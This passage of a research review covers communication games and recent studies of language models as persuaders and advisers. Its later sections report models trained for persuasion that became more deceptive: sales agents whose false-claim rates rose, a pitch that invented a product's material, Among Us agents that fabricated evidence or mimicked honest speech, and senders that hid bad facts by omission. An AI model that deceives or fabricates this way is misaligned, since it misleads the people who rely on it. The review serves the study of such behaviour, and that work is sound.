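The cycle resembles *best-response dynamics* in game theory, where each party repeatedly switches to its best response to the other's latest strategy. In Gordon and colleagues' model, this process leads to the most informative equilibrium if all messages keep their agreed order, even those the sender has stopped using.

Suppose the state can be any number from 0 to 1, the bias is 0.1, and the sender has a low, a middle and a high message. The sender starts by dividing the states into equal thirds. The receiver responds with 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, so the sender moves its boundaries down to 0.233 and 0.567. The receiver adjusts and the boundaries move down again. This repeats until the seventh change, when the sender stops using the low message. The remaining boundary then approaches 0.3, its value in the two-interval equilibrium.

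The next step depends on how the receiver responds to the abandoned message. In Gordon and colleagues' model, the low message must still indicate the lowest state, so the receiver responds with 0. A sender in state 0 wants a response of 0.1, so it prefers the middle message, which produces 0.15. No sender returns to the low message, and the process settles. If the receiver responded with 0.5, as Calvano and colleagues' receiver does, a sender in state 0.4 would start using the low message and the cycle would begin.

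Condorelli and Furlan's receiver follows neither rule. It responds to an abandoned message based on what it learned while the sender still used that message. They report that when the sender had more messages than it needed, these responses gave the sender no reason to use the extra ones.

Their agents also stop experimenting. After a million rounds, longer than most of the main runs lasted, the temperature is about 0.0007. At that temperature, a sender has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of picking a message that seems 0.02 worse than its best one. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the sender still chooses any given message at random about once every 21,000 rounds. It therefore keeps sending messages it had abandoned, and the receiver keeps responding to them with 0.5.

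The number of states probably doesn't explain the difference. In the six-state game with a bias of 0.12, the receiver's responses in the most informative equilibrium are 0, 0.3 and 0.8. A sender in state 0.4 wants 0.52, which is 0.22 away from the nearest response. If an unused message led to a response of 0.5, the gap would be only 0.02, so Calvano and colleagues' receiver would upset this equilibrium too. Condorelli and Furlan also tried nine states and found the same overall pattern with more noise. They attribute the noise to each agent having to learn about more options with the same amount of exploration.

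The cycle can occur even if the receiver doesn't know the sender's policy. Calvano and colleagues extend their proof to a receiver that learns, as long as its learning gets faster and faster relative to the sender's. They conjecture that a receiver slower than the sender would make communication less informative, because the sender would be adapting to outdated responses. The cycle might then become more extreme or collapse into babbling. Their proof doesn't cover a receiver that learns more slowly than the sender or at the same speed.

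### What the older theory predicts

Evolutionary theory gives some support to Condorelli and Furlan's result. *Evolutionary stability in games of communication* proves that when the parties' interests are identical, outcomes that pass its stability test are efficient, meaning no other outcome would be better for both. It also finds that if each message has a small cost, the sender's preferred outcome is stable. Condorelli and Furlan read this work as favouring the most informative equilibrium of the Crawford and Sobel game when a stable outcome exists, though their own agents sometimes stopped at the next most informative one.

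A little random variation can also decide whether play settles, though not always in the direction that Calvano and colleagues found. Huttegger and colleagues describe games with costly signals that have a partly honest equilibrium, in which senders sometimes signal falsely and receivers sometimes ignore the signal. When strategies spread only through their success, populations can circle this equilibrium without reaching it. With a small rate of random mutation, they instead spiral inward and settle close to it.

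The outcome can also depend on whether senders or receivers mutate more. In a version of Lewis's game where one state is more common than the other, senders and receivers that mutate at the same rate almost always develop a code. If receivers mutate much less than senders, some populations settle with almost no communication, and nearly all receivers choose the same action.

Changing strategies can carry information even when the agents' interests are completely opposed. Suppose the receiver in Lewis's two-state game still wants its action to match the state, but the sender wants it not to. As before, let *x* measure how strongly the sender's messages depend on the state, and let *y* measure how strongly the receiver's actions depend on the messages. The receiver earns 1/2 + *xy*/2 and the sender earns 1/2 − *xy*/2. If both adjust in the direction that raises their own payoff, with step size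 η, each step changes *x* and *y* to

*x* − η*y* and *y* + η*x*.

If *x* starts at 0.3 and *y* at 0, the messages are slightly informative, but the receiver ignores them at first. It then learns to follow them, so *y* rises. The sender responds by weakening its code and then reversing it. The receiver now makes mistakes, so it stops following the old code and learns the new one. The sender then reverses its code again.

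With small steps, *x* and *y* circle around babbling and never reach it. The messages carry some information except when *x* passes through zero. At *x* = 0.3, for example, they carry about 0.07 bits if the sender uses both messages equally often. But each agent earns 0.5 on average over a full circle, the same as under babbling.

Huttegger and colleagues summarise a 2012 study by Wagner of two evolving populations with completely opposed interests. The populations don't settle at an equilibrium, where their messages would carry no information, so the messages keep carrying varying amounts of it. Wagner found that the populations' strategies change chaotically, so tiny differences at the start can lead to very different behaviour later. The information can't benefit both sides in this game, because one side's gain is always the other's loss, whereas it can in Calvano and colleagues' cycle,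 because their sender and receiver both want higher actions in higher states.

Such cases may be unusual. In *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (2015), Martínez and Godfrey-Smith simulated evolving signals and found, much as in their earlier search for equilibria, that common interest strongly predicted how much information the signals carried, with rare exceptions.

### An experiment that could decide

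The two studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters. An experimenter could test each of two kinds of receiver with each of two kinds of exploration, using 21 states and a bias of 0.1 throughout.

| | Exploration fades to zero | A little exploration remains |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver learns as fast as the sender | closest to Condorelli and Furlan | untested |
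| Receiver responds at once | untested | closest to Calvano and colleagues |

If remaining exploration is enough to cause the cycle, the cycle should appear in both cells on the right. If the receiver's speed is enough, it should appear in both cells of the bottom row. If it appears only in the bottom right, both conditions are necessary. Varying the receiver's learning rate gradually, including rates below the sender's, would also test Calvano and colleagues' conjecture about slow receivers.

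A further run could test whether the cycle depends on how the receiver treats abandoned messages. The receiver would still respond at once, and some exploration would remain, but the receiver would take each abandoned message to mean the states it last stood for. If the cycle stopped, that would show that the response of 0.5 keeps it going. Calvano and colleagues report similar learning patterns when some receivers take messages at face value, but give no separate figures for diverging goals.

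All runs should be the same length, since a slow cycle can look like a settled policy in a short run. The experimenter should track policies as well as payoffs, because the agents trained by Noukhovitch and colleagues had steady losses even while their policies kept changing.

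## What changes when the agents are language models?

In Lewis's game, a symbol means nothing until two agents have learned to use it. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it connects "an outstanding student" with strong students before it plays the first round. A professor and a recruiter that are both language models therefore don't need to develop a code, but they can still learn which facts to mention, when to exaggerate and what to believe.

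Pre-existing meaning also makes the results harder to interpret. If agents that start with meaningless symbols end up sending honest messages, their training produced that honesty. A language model may be honest because honesty helps it achieve its goal, because it imitates honest people, or because its developers trained it to be honest. Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing what the experiment changed. Some researchers only test finished models, others search for better *prompts* (the written instructions a model receives), and others use rewards to adjust a model's weights.

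### Do finished models speak in intervals?

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing language models as senders in the Crawford and Sobel game, without further training. Each model saw the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. The receiver was a statistical program that estimated the average state behind each message. The table shows how much information the messages carried and the most that any equilibrium allows, both as shares of full information. It leaves out one model that often broke the required format.

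| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically sent a message equal to the state plus their own bias. With a bias of 0.12, for example, a model would send 0.52 when the state was 0.4. This is the best message for a sender that expects the receiver to take it literally, and it matches Crawford's explanation of why people reveal more than equilibrium theory predicts. The models may therefore be imitating human behaviour. Telling them to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

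The researchers then told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. Four of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The best of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, while the four non-reasoning models almost never did. The formula for the intervals is probably in the models' training data, so they may have recalled it rather than worked it out. As a check, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals too high for any equilibrium. Gemini still stated intervals from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, but GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2 per cent.

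No model used the equilibrium intervals without the hint, and doing so would have increased its loss. The receiver had already learned to subtract the bias, so at a bias of 0.12 the sender's loss was about 0.014 with open exaggeration, compared with about 0.050 if it had used the two equilibrium intervals. The experiment therefore doesn't show what these models would do if vague messages reduced the sender's loss. It also tested only biases well below 1/4, the level at which theory predicts babbling.

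Free text is also harder to measure than symbols. The original analysis used the first number in each message, so it treated the 7 in "Interval 7" as a value on the same scale as the 0.51 at the start of an interval. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80 per cent of its messages, but the analysis counted two intervals instead of seven. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the mistake by checking the wording of the messages.

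### What happens when the receiver can check some claims?

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) also tested finished models, in a game called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. Half of these facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only a few checks. The game deducts from the sender's payoff for each claim and from the receiver's for each check. The receiver then estimates all the facts and earns more for accuracy. The game rewards the sender for accurate estimates of some facts and inflated estimates of others, and penalizes it if a check exposes a lie.

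Each of five models played both roles against every model, including itself. The table gives average payoffs.

| Model | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that strong senders tend to be weak receivers. Among the four reasoning models, the two best senders were the two worst receivers, but with only four models this would happen by chance one time in six. GPT-4.1 mini, the only model without reasoning, doesn't fit the pattern, because it was a weak sender and by far the worst receiver.

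The results also depended on the opponent. If each side could choose which model plays for it, Kimi as sender and Gemini as receiver would be a stable pair with 12 facts, since neither side would gain by switching models. With 24 facts, no pair would be stable, and the best choices would form a cycle.

The researchers compared each model with whichever model did best in the same round against the same opponent, because there were too many possible messages to calculate true best responses. Against their most difficult opponents, strong models fell short of this benchmark by roughly 15 to 50 per cent. The true gap could be larger, because all five models may have missed a better strategy, or smaller, because the best model in each round may have done well partly by luck.

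Some of the gap came from wasted checks. The researchers told Grok in its prompt how often the best receivers had checked each fact and how many checks they had made. In the larger game, this cut Grok's checking costs by 19 per cent and raised its payoff by 6.5 per cent.

### From fabrication to omission

To see how checking changes what senders say, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver play two other versions of MixTalk. In the first, Grok could claim anything and the receiver couldn't check it. Grok invented and exaggerated much more than in the original game. In the second, the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact Grok mentioned. Grok largely stopped inventing things and instead left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in the second version and least accurate in the first.

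In theory, omission shouldn't work if proof is free and everyone knows that the sender has it. Suppose a used car is worth 1, 2 or 3, and the seller can prove its value. Sellers of cars worth 3 will do so. Buyers then know that a silent seller's car is worth 1 or 2, so sellers of cars worth 2 also benefit from proving it, and buyers can conclude that any seller who still stays silent has a car worth 1.

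The receivers in MixTalk usually didn't draw such a strong conclusion. When a sender left out a fact, their estimates stayed close to the average they would have expected without any message, so omission was a good way to hide bad news. But silence was less revealing than in the car example, because claims cost money and a sender might leave out a fact to save the fee.

A model could do fairly well without lying. GPT-4.1 mini left out more than half of the facts, weighted by their importance to the sender, but it misstated almost none. It still earned 0.46 as a sender, compared with 0.52 for the most successful models.

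### Does a receiver's own evidence protect it?

A rational receiver can ignore advice and rely on its own evidence, which limits how far a sender can exploit it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six already trained models do this. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best offer in an online market that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, knew the right answer and sent advice, with instructions either to help or to mislead.

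On their own, the models solved about 70 per cent of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points on average, and misleading advice lowered it by 40.6. By the trust threshold from the earlier section, *L*/(*G* + *L*), listening to advice in this way raises the success rate only if more than 40.6/(19.9 + 40.6), or about 67 per cent, of advisers are helpful.

The models had enough evidence to judge the advice. When the researchers asked them to rate each suggested action from −1 to 1, every model gave bad suggestions a negative average score and good ones a positive score. But the models still often followed the bad suggestions. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls the same problem in people credulity, meaning they trust a message too much despite knowing the sender's incentives. A general habit of agreeing could also explain the models'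 behaviour. In this experiment, the models didn't know the adviser's goal, so some trust was reasonable.

Robinson and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the models. Their program uses a model's own ratings to estimate how useful the adviser is, then compares this with the model's ability to do the task alone. With it, the models did about as well with misleading advice as with none, and kept most of the benefit of helpful advice. The study used only 24 different tasks, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

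Cheng and colleagues report better results for language models as receivers. They showed models evidence from historical criminal trials and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Without special instructions, the larger models changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. However, the models only had to weigh evidence in this task, while in the advice experiments they also had to consider why the adviser was telling them something.

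### Can a search over prompts find an equilibrium?

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* turns the recommendation letter into a game played in ordinary language. The professor model reads a description of a student and writes a letter, and the recruiter model decides whether to hire. A strategy is a set of instructions in the prompt, such as to write in a positive tone. The search changes these instructions while the models' weights stay fixed.

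The search starts with a small set of prompts for each side and then repeats four steps:

1. Play every professor prompt against every recruiter prompt and record the average payoffs.
2. Calculate an equilibrium of this payoff table, which may mix several prompts.
3. Ask a language model to write a prompt for each side that does better against the other side's current mix.
4. Add the new prompts to the table, and stop when neither side finds a new one.

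The recruiter's prompt represents commitment by including the instructions that shape the professor's letters. The professor's score includes a penalty based on the obedience constraint. In the simplest version, another model rates how strongly each letter supports the student, and the program converts this rating to a yes or no so that the results can be compared with the theory.

The professor learned to describe strong students accurately and misrepresent some of the weak ones, which is roughly what the theory recommends. After ten rounds of search, the remaining gain from switching prompts was about 0.1. If this is in the same units as the game's payoffs, it isn't negligible compared with the professor's best possible payoff of 2/3.

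Removing the obedience penalty changed the professor's rate of lying considerably, much as Lin and colleagues found for simpler agents. Hiding the professor's strategy from the recruiter had little effect, although theory predicts that communication should then fail. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* suggests that repeated play gave the professor a reason to protect its reputation. Alternatively, the professor model's earlier training may have made it reluctant to lie.

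The researchers repeated the search with a model that lacked most of this training in good behaviour. That model didn't always describe strong students accurately, whereas the ordinary model learned to do so every time. But this measure can't separate honesty from self-interest, because the professor also benefits from praising strong students. A better test would be how often each model lies about weak students.

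In a longer version, the same recruiter saw the history of letters and could punish too much lying by ignoring the professor's letters. During the search, the professor's rate of lying rose and fell several times before settling at a fairly low level.

### What does rewarding persuasion do to honesty?

Training a model's weights can make it more persuasive. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model, the sender, with reinforcement learning to persuade a fixed receiver. The reward was how far the receiver's stated position moved in the direction the sender wanted. The small model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and the improvement carried over to other receivers.

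A single reward at the end of a conversation with many turns makes it hard to tell which message worked. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards the sender after every turn, based on the fixed receiver's answers to questions about its beliefs. Training against more varied receivers also helps. In the trial game, Cheng and colleagues found that senders trained against receivers with different biases changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than senders trained only against Bayesian receivers.

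None of these rewards depends directly on whether the message is true. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured how this kind of training affects honesty. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty readers, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, which was not itself trained, chose between them, and training made the model more likely to write the more popular version. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments.

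The next table shows the results of the second method. The win rate is how often readers preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's. The last two columns give the share of messages that another model judged to contain false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
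| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. Some relative increases were large, such as 189 per cent for Qwen's social media posts, but most messages still contained no detected falsehood. El and Zou's summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama's first training method and the deception figure from its second.

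False claims can't explain most of the gain in sales. Llama's win rate rose 5.9 points above an even split, while the share of pitches with false claims rose by only 0.3 points. Even if each extra false claim had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 points of the gain. The rest must have other causes, such as style, emphasis or misleading claims that the judge missed. People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, so the improvement wasn't limited to simulated readers.

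One example shows the opposite change from the one in MixTalk. A watch case's description didn't include its material, and the untrained model didn't mention one. After the first kind of training, the model wrote "high-quality materials" in its pitch, and after the second it wrote that the case was silicone. The simulated customers could not check this claim and did not learn from experience, so they gave the model no reason to avoid it.

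### What happens when both sides learn?

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the weights of models on both sides of a game based on *Among Us*, in which four crewmates share a goal and one secret imposter has the opposite goal. The crewmates try to complete tasks while the imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to remove.

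The babbling trap appeared even though every player already knew English. The researchers first trained a model to identify the imposter, then rewarded it mainly for winning the game. It soon lost this ability and voted for players at random. The result of a long game gave it little information about whether it had understood a particular message.

Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals. The first trained each crewmate to listen by having it predict the imposter after every message. The second rewarded a crewmate for speaking, by an amount equal to the total change in the probability that crewmates assigned to the true imposter. If three crewmates each raised that probability from 0.25 to 0.45, for example, the speaker earned 0.6. Together, the two signals doubled the win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from listening, because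 the model could already write useful messages once others listened to them.

Words didn't always keep their existing meanings during training. Without a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's language, the agents began to produce random words. In some runs, the crewmates instead learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. This worked well until an imposter learned to stay silent too. The researchers prevented this convention of silence by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed, so the others had to work with a partner that didn't know it.

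The imposters learned to copy the crewmates' way of speaking and accuse someone else. Like the professor's letters for weak students, these messages worked because they looked the same as honest ones. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter. Even so, the trained crewmates won 51 to 56 per cent of games against imposters that had trained to beat them.

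Although the crewmates shared a goal, they sometimes invented evidence to persuade others to vote for the real imposter. Their reward depended on whether the listeners reached the right conclusion, not on whether the evidence was true.

In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two separate models, each with its own reward. In one task, the models divided books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each model, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree. The table shows how often the larger models reached a deal when both were trained and when only one was trained against a fixed partner.

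| Training | With training partner | With GLM-5.2, a new partner | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| against a fixed Qwen model | 89.7% | 79.4% | 56.3% |
| against a fixed DeepSeek model | 86.4% | 88.4% | 46.2% |
| both sides learn | 97.4% | 93.9% | 71.3% |

Models that had trained together did best with each other, so they had developed habits suited to their partner even though they shared a language. They also did well with a new partner, unlike agents that communicate in arbitrary codes. Wang and colleagues argue that training against a fixed partner teaches a model to exploit that partner. The Qwen result supports this, but the model trained against DeepSeek did slightly better with a new partner. Its poor result with a copy of itself may only show that two stubborn negotiators often fail to agree.

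Both models benefited from making a deal, but agreement rates alone do not show that one benefited more than the other. When the jointly trained models agreed, one received 56 per cent of what it would have earned by taking every item, and the other received 81 per cent.

In the second task, a sales agent tried to persuade a customer interested in a car to agree to further contact. The agent was rewarded mainly for success, and the customer for behaving realistically and making rational decisions. When the two shared a reward instead, they learned habits that raised their scores without making the agent better at selling to new customers. When both sides were trained without measures such as practice against older versions of the other model, the sales agent's performance collapsed and its messages became repetitive.

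With these measures, the larger sales agent succeeded at least once in three calls with 89.6 per cent of new simulated customers, up from 62.8 per cent before reinforcement learning. But its rate of false claims rose from 2.5 to 8.5 per cent, and a smaller model's rose from 10.3 to 28.6 per cent. Training the customer as well did not keep the sales agent truthful, perhaps because the customer's reward did not depend on detecting false claims or on whether the car suited its needs.
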